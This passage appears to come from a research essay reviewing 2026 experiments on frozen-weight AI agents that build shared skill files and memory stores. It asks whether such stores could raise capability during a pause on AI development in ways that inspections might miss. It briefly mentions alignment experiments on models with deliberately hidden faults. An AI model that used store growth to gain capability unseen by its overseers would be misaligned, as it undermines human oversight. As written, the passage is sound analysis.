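The repair begins with a model reading the record of the failed run and picking the one skill most responsible. If that skill has been used a minimum number of times and has failed too often, the system writes a new skill or rebuilds the old one around a different approach. Otherwise it edits the existing files, for example by adding a warning about the mistake. It then writes a small test for the revised skill and undoes the edit if the test fails. The agent then tries the original task again, and the repair can repeat for a set number of rounds.

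If the system replaces skills that succeed less than 40% of the time over at least five uses, it would replace a skill for submitting training jobs that had succeeded twice and failed six times. It would edit a skill with six successes and two failures. The threshold keeps the system from endlessly patching a bad method, and the test offers some protection against breaking a good one. However, the quality of the test depends on the model that creates it, and the judge needs a reference answer. Open research questions have no reference answer, so a laboratory would need another way to grade the work.

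As the store grows, choosing the right skill becomes harder. Ordinary search favors skills on the same subject as the request, which may be the wrong ones. For example, "start a training job" and "recover a crashed training job" share most of their words but call for different actions. The designers therefore trained a router to favor skills that would complete the task. They collected about 8,000 skills from public code repositories and sampled about 3,000 of them. A language model wrote requests that each skill should handle and similar-sounding requests that it shouldn't, and another model call filtered out bad examples.

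The router is a small model with about 0.6 billion weights that turns skills and requests into lists of numbers. The score s(d, q) measures how well skill d matches request q. For each skill, training minimizes

L = −log [ Σ exp(s(d, q⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(d, q)/τ) ]

The top sum covers requests that the skill should handle, and the bottom sum covers all requests in the batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the router distinguishes between close scores. If the right requests contribute 60% of the bottom sum, the loss is 0.51, and at 90% it falls to 0.11. Training therefore raises the scores of right matches relative to plausible wrong ones.

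On 140 invented requests, the trained router ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, compared with 54% for the same model without this training and 32% for keyword search. But the share of real tasks completed rose only from 79% to 80%, so the extra training may matter less than starting with a decent model. Training the router also changes some weights, though not the language model's, so it is debatable whether the system as a whole still counts as frozen.

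### Spark: short rules, written afterwards

Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Spark, tested it on simulated customer service for a bank. Spark mostly collects single sentences, whereas Memento-Skills rewrites folders of instructions and code. Spark is also stricter about when agents may save lessons. If an agent tries to save one in the middle of a conversation, the system acknowledges the request but stores nothing, because the agent may be confidently wrong and other agents could pick up the mistake before anyone knows the outcome.

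Once the conversation ends, the same agent learns whether it succeeded and gets one more turn to write a rule. After a success, it saves a rule in the form WHEN this situation arises, THEN take this action. After a failure, it writes a WHEN–THEN rule from the correct solution if it receives one. If it knows only that it failed, it may write only a warning to AVOID the action it took, and its instructions forbid it from guessing the right answer.

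A rule might read: WHEN a customer reports a lost card but expects to find it, THEN freeze the card and do not cancel it. A validator checks that the rule contains, word for word, any specific account type or reason code in the correct solution. If any are missing, the validator rejects the rule and lists them so the agent can try again. This prevents a common loss of detail in summaries, where "use reason code 14" becomes "choose the appropriate code".

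Two rules can also describe situations that look alike but require different actions. The agent must then write one branching rule that lists what to look for in each case and keeps both verified actions unchanged. In all other cases, it may not weaken or contradict a verified rule, even if a later experience seems to conflict with it. It can only save a separate note about the conflict.

Spark then curates what the agents have written. Automatic filters reject malicious or low-value entries and merge duplicates into existing ones. Other processes remove decayed entries, reconcile conflicts, and write new, more general rules from clusters of related ones. Agents also rate the rules they retrieve, and these ratings affect how highly Spark ranks the rules later. In the experiments, no person reviewed the store.

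These safeguards depend heavily on accurate feedback. In the benchmark, agents always received accurate feedback on whether they had succeeded, but in real deployments it can be late, wrong or missing. A rule that an agent wrongly marks as verified would be harder to correct than an ordinary note, because later agents are instructed not to weaken it.

### Prose memory and executable memory

Some lessons can be written as programs, which makes them testable. In Fox, Wang and colleagues' *PRO-LONG* (2026), agents play the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by acting. The harness logs every action and the resulting board, and the agent searches the log by writing code. From their experiments, Fox and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the log and the ability to run code on it, and little to the agent's own notes.

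In one game, an agent wrote its theory of the rules as a simulator. It then wrote a script that replayed the recorded actions through the simulator and compared each predicted board with the real one. A mismatch exposed an error, and the agent revised the rule. If the agent had instead written "the block moves two squares" in a text file, it might have missed the error, because a model would have had to reread the sentence, remember the relevant part of the record and notice the conflict.

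*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an earlier agent that relied on prose notes. When it condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106, it listed a guess about how many moves it had under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and from then on it treated the guess as fact. The paper's later agents used the same logging set-up as PRO-LONG and kept most of their knowledge in scripts. They still took notes, and never removed old claims from them. In one game, the notes described the player as two cells wide, corrected this to one cell, then went back to two. Both versions stayed in the file, and the agent settled such conflicts by checking the log.

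Wu and colleagues also traced what happened to agents' scripts when a game moved to a new level. Agents neither reused nor rewrote 74% of them. Only 33 of the 630 calls between scripts crossed levels, because most scripts had details of a particular level built in. When an agent did carry knowledge forward, it usually wrote a new version of the script that kept the general rules. For example, a simulator for level six of one game kept five functions from level five and replaced four that described the old layout.

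The worst errors came from facts that were true on one level but not the next. In one game, the direction of a control reversed between levels. Replaying the old log could not reveal the problem, because the old setting was correct for everything in it. Two of the three runs with the strongest model solved this by making the direction a parameter that had to be supplied each time the script ran. The third kept a fixed value and repeated the mistake a level later.

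Code is therefore easier to disprove than prose, but only against situations that somebody has recorded. Agents can test a laboratory's measurement scripts this way by running them on old results and comparing the answers. Much of what researchers learn, such as which research directions look promising, is harder to test this way. Each agent could see only the files for its own game, so these runs cannot show whether agents would reuse scripts more often in a library that many of them maintained for months.

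### Shared stores

Most agent memory used to serve one user or one agent. Tablan and colleagues argued in 2025 that this wastes experience, and compared a shared store to the online communities where programmers traded solutions before AI assistants drew many of them away. Their system, Spark, stores everything agents learn on a server, where any agent connected to the same memory can find it, even if it runs on a different model.

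Copilot shares lessons more narrowly, only within a single project. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing code learns how a project names and formats its log files. A second agent follows the same conventions when building a new service for the project, and a third uses them to find the right log while debugging. Lessons can come only from the work of people who may edit the project, and only people who may read the project can start tasks that use them.

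Agents with frozen weights can improve faster if they share a memory. Suppose that 1,000 agents would each lose two hours to the same fault in a laboratory's job queue. With separate memories, they would lose 2,000 hours in total. With a shared memory, the first agent to write a clear warning could save the other 999 from the fault. In practice the saving would be smaller, since some agents would hit the fault at the same time and others might not search for the warning or might use the wrong search terms. A shared memory would also spread a false warning just as quickly.

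### EvoLib: merging and ranking lessons

A shared store soon fills up with overlapping lessons. EvoLib, a method from Microsoft Research, merges similar lessons and gives each one a weight that affects how often agents see it. *EvoLib* describes this as the difference between memory and learning, because a growing archive of experiences becomes harder to use without refinement.

*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni et al., 2026) starts with an empty library and a frozen model. For each problem, the model makes several attempts, each with a different sample of library entries in its context. It then grades its own attempts without outside feedback. For programming problems, it writes tests and counts how many each attempt passes. For mathematics, it mainly checks whether each attempt matches the answer that most attempts agree on.

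The model extracts two kinds of entry from the best attempt. Skills are reusable pieces of a solution, such as a function, and insights are lessons about mistakes, such as a reminder to rescale the data before fitting a certain kind of model. For each new entry, the system finds the most similar existing entry of the same kind and prompts the model to judge whether the two belong together. If they do, the model writes one combined entry; otherwise, the system stores the new entry separately.

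Two quantities determine an entry's weight. Information gain measures how good the attempt that produced a skill was, compared with the average attempt at the same problem. Future information gain measures whether attempts go better when the entry is in the context:

Information gain = log(average score of attempts that produced the skill) − log(average score of all attempts)

Future information gain = log(average score with the entry) − log(average score without it)

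Suppose four attempts at a problem score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, averaging 0.6, and the system extracts a skill that appears only in the best attempt. The skill's information gain is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. On a later problem, two attempts with the skill average 0.7 and two without it average 0.35, so its future information gain is log(0.7/0.35), or about 0.69. The skill's weight is its highest information gain plus its average future information gain, here about 1.10. Insights are weighted only by future information gain, because they don't directly form part of a solution.

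The future term favors entries useful as building blocks because it rewards whatever improves later attempts. Averaging it over many problems also reduces the effect of a single grading mistake. When a more general skill appears, the older one gradually loses weight, but the system never has to delete it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, results were worse without merging, especially with larger compute budgets, and separate libraries for each problem did worse than a shared one.

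Merging can also destroy information, because repeated rewriting may remove the conditions under which a lesson applies or combine lessons from different kinds of task. EvoLib merges only entries that the model judges similar in meaning and function, and ranks the result by how well it works. Spark requires exact wording, which protects against this loss more directly but keeps rules closer to the cases that produced them.

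EvoLib depends on the model being a useful judge of its own work. Xu and colleagues expect it to do best where checking a solution is easier than finding one, as in programming, and say that other tasks may need a strong outside checker. Much alignment research probably belongs with these other tasks. An agent can test whether a script runs, but has no simple test for whether a model with a deliberately hidden fault resembles the real danger closely enough for the experiment to be useful.

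## What experiments show about stored skills and memory

In 2026, several teams gave the same frozen model the same tasks with and without stored skills or memory. The store more than doubled the success rate in some experiments and produced no measurable gain in others.

### Repeating the same banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues found one of the larger gains when they tested Spark, their company's memory system, on 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. The agent succeeds if a program finds the bank's database in the right state at the end. The best published systems complete only about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt.

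The researchers compared three agents that could all search the policy documents, so any difference between them shows what memory adds to ordinary document search. The first agent remembered nothing between conversations. After each conversation, the second learned only whether it had succeeded. The third also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. The second and third agents started with an empty store and wrote rules into it after each conversation. Each agent attempted every task four times.

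| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | Corrections after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, succeeded 1.6 times as often when told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 started from a much higher success rate and still gained about 15 percentage points from corrections, compared with Mistral's 11, so memory does not help only weak models.

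Nearly all of the gain came from repeating tasks. On the first attempt, the three Mistral agents solved 6, 5 and 9 of the 97 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fourth attempt, the agent with corrections solved 23. The researchers ran every task once before repeating any, so an agent near the end of the first round already had lessons from most of the other tasks, but those lessons didn't noticeably help. Tablan and colleagues suspect the tasks have too little in common, since each depends on its own rule.

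Corrections also give the agent the answer. Spark's rules copy the important details word for word, so an agent that fails, stores the correct solution and retrieves it next time may only be looking up an answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that the agent still has to recognize the situation a rule describes. That is fair, but most of the new information came from the grader. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections, but only 5 when the feedback was limited to success or failure.

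The smaller gain is more relevant to a hold, because agents doing research would rarely have a grader who knew the answers. That gain was about 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 7, and much of it was in reliability. After solving a task, this agent solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the agent without memory. The agent without memory solved so few tasks, though, that the comparison is shaky.

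The benchmark's strictest score counts a task only if the agent solves it on all four attempts. Memory did not improve Mistral's result on this score, which was 3.1% in all three conditions. But an agent that fails once, learns the rule and then succeeds three times gets no credit, so the score can't measure this kind of improvement.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct. Tablan and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result, though they released their data and code so that others can check it.

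### Giving one model's store to another

Tablan and colleagues also froze the store that each model had built with corrections and gave the other model read-only access to it. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's store, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. The weaker model's notes helped the stronger one because the two had solved somewhat different tasks.

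Mistral did better with Sonnet's store than with its own, which had brought it to only 17.0%. This is partly because Sonnet's store was full from the start, whereas Mistral's own store began empty. But even on its fourth attempt, with three rounds of lessons in its own store, Mistral solved only 24% of the tasks. Sonnet had solved nearly twice as many tasks while building its store (62 compared with 32), so its rules covered more situations, and they may also have been clearer.

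With the other model's store, each model succeeded on about 31% of its attempts at tasks that it had never solved without memory but that the other had solved while building the store. Sonnet had only seven such tasks, so its result is weak evidence. Both stores also contained corrections, so some of the information passed between the models was the grader's answers.

Stores may not always transfer this well. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier project, MemCollab, in which one model's memory could make another model perform worse than it did with no memory, because the notes recorded the first model's habits along with useful facts.

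Still, the result shows that a weaker model can gain ability from a store built by a stronger one. If a hold withdrew the strongest models but left their files in use, the remaining models might perform better than tests without those files would suggest.

### New questions in familiar subjects

Much useful work involves new problems, so a more demanding test has agents practice on one set of questions and then answer different ones. *Memento-Skills*, whose agents rewrite their skill files after failures, used this test on two benchmarks. GAIA has practical questions that require web searches and several reasoning steps, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard academic questions in eight subjects.

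| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 788 |
| Test questions | 65 | 342 |
| Skills before and after training | 5 and 41 | 5 and 235 |
| Training score, first and last round | 65.1% and 91.6% | 30.8% and 54.5% |
| Test score, full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |
| Test score, system that can't rewrite or add skills | 52.3% | 17.9% |

The training scores rose sharply, but the agent was retrying the same questions after a judge had compared its answers with the correct ones. The test scores are better evidence because the questions were new. On Humanity's Last Exam, the full system answered more than twice as many test questions correctly as the reduced one. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark's clear division into subjects, since a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another.

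The GAIA result is harder to interpret. The researchers examined individual cases and found that the agent never used most of its trained skills during the test, because no test question was similar enough. So reusing skills may not explain much of the 13.7-point gap. The general tips the system saves after failures may have helped, and chance could account for part of the gap, which amounts to about nine questions out of 65.

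The comparison system is also a weak baseline, because it is the researchers' own system with skill learning switched off rather than a well-built agent that starts with nothing. The full system scored 66.0% on new GAIA questions, almost the same as the 65.1% it scored on its first attempts at the training questions. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it gives no sign that training made the agent much better at unfamiliar questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the system scored 38.7% on new questions and 30.8% on its first attempts at the training questions, which looks more like real improvement.

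*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in each of five subjects (healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work), ordered by difficulty so that later tasks often need skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. A control agent attempted the same tasks but started each one without its history or skill files.

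Agents that kept their experience did better than control agents in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject. The average gain was 0.078 on the benchmark's reward scale, or about 17%. It ranged from 0.052 in mathematics to 0.149 in healthcare. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex gained the most and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the least, although Opus had the best scores without any experience. These figures exclude tasks on which either agent failed to produce a valid output file, and the gain was slightly smaller when all tasks were included.

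Guan and colleagues then checked whether the skill files were responsible. In three subjects, they ran GPT-5.3-Codex through the same sequence with the same feedback, but let it use only its own history, without writing skill files. The average scores were 0.466 for the control, 0.605 with history alone and 0.602 with history and skill files. The files added nothing on average. They helped on tasks that needed an exact answer or a working program, but the agent did better without them on open-ended questions, perhaps because the files had become too closely fitted to how the benchmark graded earlier tasks.

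Despite this result, skill files could still be useful to a frozen model over a longer period. A history of 100 tasks may fit in a model's context, perhaps in shortened form, but the history of six months' work by a thousand agents would not, so agents would have to rely on what they had saved in files. The experiment didn't test that, because the agents with skill files also kept their history.

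A single average can also hide two kinds of learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) separates what an agent carries over to the first task of a new type from what it learns from feedback after starting on that type. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent that kept a notepad carried knowledge over best but adapted less well to new information. AGENTCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction in coding, research and reasoning tasks by running agents through the same sequence twice. A hold would need both measurements, because knowledge that carries over to new types of task widens what the system can do, while quick adaptation may fade when the work changes.

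### Puzzles that return, and the wiped-memory control

In all these experiments, the model could have drawn on knowledge from its training. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) reduced this problem by using ARC puzzles, which require almost no outside knowledge. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one grid of colored squares into another, and the agent must work out the rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

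The agent faces 200 puzzles in a row, which use only 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the agent can't reuse old answers but can solve a puzzle immediately if it remembers the rule. The agent sees a label for each rule, so it can easily tell when one has returned.

An agent uses one point of a 16-point budget for each example it requests and each wrong answer, up to eight of each. A puzzle it never solves counts as the full 16 points. The score is the average share of the budget used, and lower is better.

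To find out how much of the score is due to memory, Lenton and colleagues run the same agent through the same puzzles again, but before each puzzle they delete everything it has saved. They call this second run the reset. A more capable model or a better harness lowers the cost of both runs, so the difference between them isolates the effect of memory.

They also calculate how much an agent with perfect memory could save. It would pay the full price the first time it met a rule and nothing afterward. The gap between this ideal agent and the wiped one is the learnable budget, which gives the main measure:

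Share learned = (wiped agent's cost − learning agent's cost) / (wiped agent's cost − perfect agent's cost)

Suppose the wiped agent uses 40% of the budget. First meetings make up one eighth of the puzzles, so a perfect agent would use about 5%, and the learnable budget is 35 percentage points. An agent that uses 26% saves 14 of those points, a share of 0.4. If memory makes an agent worse, its share is negative.

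Lenton and colleagues tried three publicly available harnesses, prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The instructions stated that rules would return with new grids and that examples cost points. When the agents and harnesses decided for themselves what to keep, none of the three saved a measurable amount. In a second version, a message after each puzzle asked the agent to save anything that could help later. In a third, the researchers instructed the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it under the rule's label, and run it first whenever the rule came back.

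The table shows how many percentage points of the budget each version saved with GPT-6 Luna at high reasoning effort, compared with the same harness with no guidance and a wiped memory. The figures combine three orderings of the same puzzles.

| Instructions and memory | prime-agent | hermes-agent | openclaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about saving | −0.3 | −1.7 | 0.1 |
| Asked to save anything useful | 6.6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
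| Detailed guidance, memory wiped | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Detailed guidance, memory kept | 12.4 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

The third row separates the effect of elicitation from that of accumulation. Without memory, the advice accounted for at most 2.4 points of the gain, and the rest came from keeping the programs. At low reasoning effort, the advice accounted for more, 7.2 of the 16.6 points that openclaw saved.

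The harnesses with detailed guidance saved 0.17 to 0.62 of the learnable budget, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. Those with only a request to store anything useful ranged from −0.22 to 0.50. For comparison, a simple program that the researchers wrote to automatically store and rerun solutions saved 0.49 to 0.62.

### Saving the right things and finding them again

The three harnesses failed for different reasons. In prime-agent, a note lasts beyond the session only if the agent marks it as global. The instructions explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never marked a note as global in 600 sessions. The agent in hermes-agent did save skill files and loaded them on nearly every return, but they mostly contained general advice about solving puzzles. That advice saved no points, and the agent ran code far less often with the files than without them. Openclaw copies a note into the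 memory loaded in every session only after the agent has searched for it several times, which never happened.

Asking openclaw to save more notes did not solve the problem, because it still did not look for them. At high reasoning effort, it wrote 84 notes but opened one for the right puzzle only 1 of the 131 times it returned to a puzzle. The detailed guidance worked because it told the agent where to look as well as what to write.

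Retrieval also limited GLM-5.3 Flash, another frozen model that Lenton and colleagues ran in prime-agent. GLM saved notes without guidance and had written a rule for each of the 25 puzzle types by the end. But the harness listed only six notes at the start of each puzzle, and it chose them without information about which puzzle was coming. The right note appeared on only 40 of the 154 occasions when one existed. The agent used 10.6% of the budget on those 40 occasions and 23.7% on the other 114, almost as much as it used on returning puzzles when its memory was wiped.

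Over three complete runs, GLM without guidance spent 25% less on fresh puzzles with familiar rules than the version with its memory wiped. That was about half of what the model saved when a program stored the examples it had already obtained and showed them again. With detailed guidance, GLM saved 74% in the first run. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained nothing measurable from guidance alone. It improved only when GLM wrote the notes and both models had the guidance, and it then saved 34%.

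Qwen's problem was partly that it didn't open the files. When the researchers put all 71 of GLM's files directly into Qwen's context, about 89,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the saving rose to 64%. An inspector who judges a store only by how much a weak agent gains from it could badly underestimate what it contains.

These results have some caveats. One of prime-agent's built-in tools for reviewing its memory failed to load in the main experiments, although a rerun with the tool working showed no difference beyond chance. The researchers' setup also kept openclaw's memory search from working properly in the runs without guidance. Most runs used fairly small models on the easiest of the three ARC editions, and a stronger model might need less guidance. The first author works for a company that builds agent systems, though not these three.

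### Puzzles with new rules

Supporters of a hold have most reason to worry if agents get better at tasks they have never done. Lenton and colleagues tested this by freezing each agent after its 200 puzzles and giving it 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The stores helped very little on these. GLM with detailed guidance had saved 74% on familiar rules but saved 7% on new ones, too little to distinguish from zero. Qwen with all of GLM's files in its context saved 2%. The clearest exception was GLM without any guidance, which saved about 8% on new rules over three runs. This small gain persisted when the researchers repeated the test many more times.

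A program that solves one puzzle probably won't solve another, but the puzzles' rules share parts. Software that generates the puzzles builds all 400 original training rules from 160 basic functions, such as shifting an object or filling a set of squares. An agent that saved these functions could in principle combine them to solve new puzzles.

Lenton and colleagues asked GLM to keep a library of small, reusable functions. The library grew to 75 functions, but most were whole solutions, and 21 of the 25 programs GLM kept were a single call to one of them. The researchers then gave GLM the right functions, 131 in total, but this still produced no savings on new puzzles. GLM used the functions in fewer than one puzzle in ten and wrote its own code for the rest.

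This finding is limited because an agent needs at least one example to work out a new rule, and no library can replace that example. Examples made up most of what GLM used on new puzzles, so even a very useful library could have saved less than half of the total. Agents in a laboratory usually have more steps to shorten, and might benefit more from shared code.

Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's moves saved 29% on puzzles with new rules and 57% on puzzles with familiar ones. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles in each test, up from 13 to 26 before training. Part of the improvement came from Qwen learning to operate the harness, which it had struggled with. Still, on puzzles with familiar rules, putting GLM's files in Qwen's context worked as well as training, while on puzzles with new rules it worked far worse. If that pattern holds more widely, agents with frozen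 weights can still learn specific jobs, but freezing restricts the kind of learning that matters most for new problems.

### Gains from a better harness

Some large jumps in agents' scores come from the harness and involve no accumulation. Lenton and colleagues ran GLM in a bare loop that let it request examples and submit answers but gave it no tools. It solved about 78% of the new puzzles and used about 41% of the budget. They also ran it in prime-agent, a harness that let it write code and test a rule before submitting an answer. There it solved about 94% and used about 23% of the budget, although its memory was wiped before every puzzle.

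That improvement was available on the first day and did not grow with experience. A harness can also lower performance. Qwen solved 31 of 100 new puzzles in the bare loop but only 18 in prime-agent, because it often failed to produce a reply that the harness could read.

The distinction matters for interpreting high scores on ARC-AGI-3, the edition made up of interactive games. Lenton and colleagues mention a harness that keeps notes on each game between runs and has reached the maximum score on the public games. The agent does accumulate knowledge this way, but its notes cover the same games it then replays, and nobody has tested the system on other games.

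### Which conditions produce gains

The gains are largest when agents repeat the same kind of job, smaller when they answer new questions in a familiar subject, and almost zero when they have to discover a new rule. Agents in a laboratory do all three kinds of work. They submit jobs to the same queue every day and run the same measurement code, so files about the queue and the code should help a great deal. Running an experiment that resembles last month's is more like the benchmark of five subjects, where experience added about 17%.

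Trustworthy feedback also matters. In the banking experiment, Mistral gained nearly three times as much from corrections as from learning only whether it had succeeded. The puzzle agents got definitive feedback on each answer and could check a program against examples before saving it. A failed job in a queue gives similarly clear feedback, but it may take months to learn whether a proposed research direction was good.

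The third condition is guidance on what to keep and where to find it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) suggests that a single shared memory can be slightly worse than no learning. In its code repair experiment, agents that kept a separate memory for each family of tasks scored 0.063 higher than agents that put everything in one memory, and 0.055 higher than agents whose memory never changed. With a single memory, lessons from one family apparently misled agents working on another. The system with separate memories also tested each new skill before storing it.

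People can supply such guidance and can also write the skill files. According to Guan and colleagues, SkillsBench (Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks with and without human-written skill files, and well-written files from experts improved performance significantly. In Guan and colleagues' own experiment, agents that had a record of past work did no better, on average, when they also had skill files they had written themselves. Weaker models also wrote worse skill libraries. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills, compared with 205 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but used its skills less often.

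Good guidance is easy to spread. The instructions that increased the puzzle agents' savings from almost nothing to a large amount described a simple procedure, which any laboratory could copy into its harness in an afternoon. So a long record of agents failing to learn from their own notes is weak evidence that they will keep failing. An inspector might find no growth in capability for five months and then a jump in the sixth, when someone improves the instructions and the agents start using the notes they had already stored.

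Few of these experiments involve research, the work agents would mostly do during a hold. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a test closer to research, in which agents work through a series of machine learning tasks, forming hypotheses, editing and running code, and choosing a final solution within a fixed budget. The test measures how whatever they carry over from earlier tasks affects where they start, what they explore and how well they finish.

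Until there is more evidence from work like this, the best guess is that the laboratory's July agent will have improved unevenly. It should be much faster at jobs that earlier agents have already done and somewhat better at variations on them. It might be no better than the January agent at inventing a new way to detect a hidden fault, though it would reach that problem sooner, with more of its budget left.

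## Whether gains compound or level off over months

A ten-year hold would give a store twenty times as long to grow as the six months between January and July. The extra time would matter a great deal if every useful file made the next one easier to produce, and much less if files went out of date as fast as agents wrote new ones. Nobody has measured which happens. The published experiments run for hours or days, and no controlled study appears to have followed a frozen model and its store for weeks or months.

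Some of the experiments are shorter than they sound. The research agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* worked through streams of three to five tasks, usually with half an hour for each. *SEAR* (2026), a project in which AI agents learn to control robots, allowed up to 12 hours of practice on each physical task. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tests agents in 18 changing environments, but its cinema booking service, for example, sends them only a couple of dozen requests. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 200 sessions. A laboratory with 1,000 agents running three sessions a day each would complete 200 sessions in under two hours.

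### A simple model of a growing store

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the number of useful items in a store. Each month agents add r items in the course of their ordinary work. Existing items help them create g × S more, and d × S items go stale:

Next month's stock = S + r + g × S − d × S

If d is larger than g, the stock levels off at r / (d − g). With r = 100 and d = 0.10, that is 1,000 items if g = 0 and 2,000 if g = 0.05. If g = 0.12, items are added faster than they go stale and the stock grows without limit, with its doubling time approaching 35 months.

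| Time since the store was empty | g = 0 | g = 0.05 | g = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 469 | 530 | 631 |
| 1 year | 718 | 919 | 1,341 |
| 3 years | 977 | 1,684 | 5,199 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 1,996 | 48,826 |

After six months the three stores are hard to tell apart, but after ten years one is nearly fifty times the size of another. So even a careful six-month trial might not show which kind of store a laboratory has.

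Whether growth levels off depends only on the difference between g and d, so good maintenance can matter as much as productive agents. With g = 0.05, cutting d from 0.10 to 0.04 would let the store grow without limit instead of levelling off at 2,000 items. The ceiling also rises with r. The laboratory that saved one item from every hundred sessions would add 900 a month, and its store would level off at 9,000 even if no item helped to produce another.

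Capability does not grow in proportion to the number of useful items. The first file about the job queue saves hours for every agent, while the five-thousandth file may describe a fault that occurs twice a year. If each doubling of the stock added the same number of points to an exam score, even the fastest-growing store in the table would eventually need 35 months for each such gain. The value of r would probably also fall as agents ran out of easy lessons.

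### How quickly stores decay

One source of decay is compaction, in which a model rewrites a long text as a shorter one to save space. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude condense 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Working from the summary, Claude answered 40% of questions about the facts correctly and replied that it lacked the information for the other 60%.

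The loss of instructions was harder to notice. Zahn and Chana planted 20 unusual project rules in a long conversation, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. Of these rules, 91% survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. The model did not indicate that any rules were missing and kept working in ways that broke them.

Lessons about how to do a job may be lost more easily than general knowledge. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 62.0% of general knowledge survived three rounds of compaction, compared with 36.3% of corrections to procedures and 31.5% of facts about particular events. Corrections to procedures are the closest of the three to what agents put in a skill file. If each round removed the same share of corrections, that share would be about 29%. If the store in the illustration were compacted once a month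 at that loss rate, it would level off at about 350 items instead of 1,000.

But a laboratory doesn't have to compact its store, since disk space is cheap. Zahn and Chana tested an alternative of their own that saves each fact as a separate database entry under an exact key. It answered every direct question correctly, but only 78.9% of questions that required linking several facts. Exact keys work well when the question names the entry, such as a particular drug's effect on a particular protein. But an agent investigating a training run that has stalled for no obvious reason doesn't know which key to look up. It would have to search by similarity of meaning, and when Zahn and Chana tried that on deliberately confusable facts, the right fact ranked first only 20% of the time.

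Zhu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. With GPT-6 Luna, plain document search lost no facts, but its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points as similar entries crowded out the right one. It gave an outdated value about half the time for facts that had changed. A system that kept rewriting a summary tracked changes much better but lost 56% of its facts.

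Such losses aren't inevitable. When Claude Haiku 5.5 managed its own memory, it lost about 1% of its facts and gave outdated values for about 4% of those that had changed. However, the history was only 50 sessions long, and Zhu and colleagues also found that any memory with a tight size limit deteriorated under every model they tried. A better model helped only at the stages it carried out itself. For example, it could write better notes, but it couldn't use a note that the search tool never returned. During a hold the model stays the same, so improvements would have to come from the harness. A hold does remove one cause of loss, because some memories lose facts when a new model takes over their upkeep.

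Tests like these probably overstate how well the memory works, because they ask direct questions. Zhu and colleagues also gave agents tasks that required a remembered fact without mentioning it, such as writing an email to "my gym". Accuracy fell, and most of the failed emails still looked finished.

A related problem arises when an agent's session never ends. Voss (2026) reports that in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, by Romain Froger and co-authors, agents that worked through sequences of tasks without any reset became noticeably less reliable as old files and earlier errors piled up. Voss, a journalist, gives no figure for the drop, so this is weak evidence about its size. The researchers tested a remedy, training models on long sequences, but frozen weights would rule it out.

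Deleting saved work is an easier remedy. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents on long data-analysis jobs took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a job than early on, so they probably checked less of their own work. Wiping the working environment partway through helped agents whose saved work was poor but hurt those whose saved work was good. A laboratory could likewise test its agents with and without their store and delete the store if it made them worse, so accumulation need not leave them worse off than when they started.

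Some items are wrong when an agent writes them. The early puzzle agent that Wu and colleagues studied had no way to test the guess it recorded as confirmed fact. Even tested skills can fail. In the robot experiments of *SEAR*, six practice runs reached ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting skills worked in all ten scenes that human operators set up, and two worked in only four. The agents had reset the scene themselves between attempts, mostly to easy starting positions. When one agent practiced pushing a T-shaped block into place, it had to turn the block by more than 90 degrees in 10 of 64 attempts, compared with 6 of the operators' 10 scenes.

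Lenton and colleagues cite an experiment with similar grid puzzles in which a memory that the model kept rewriting helped at first and then deteriorated. A store could do the same over months if nobody maintained it. But the losses come mostly from design choices, and a laboratory that kept its original records and rewrote little could probably avoid the worst of them. It would still have to find the right item, which gets harder as the store grows.

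### Whether old items help create new ones

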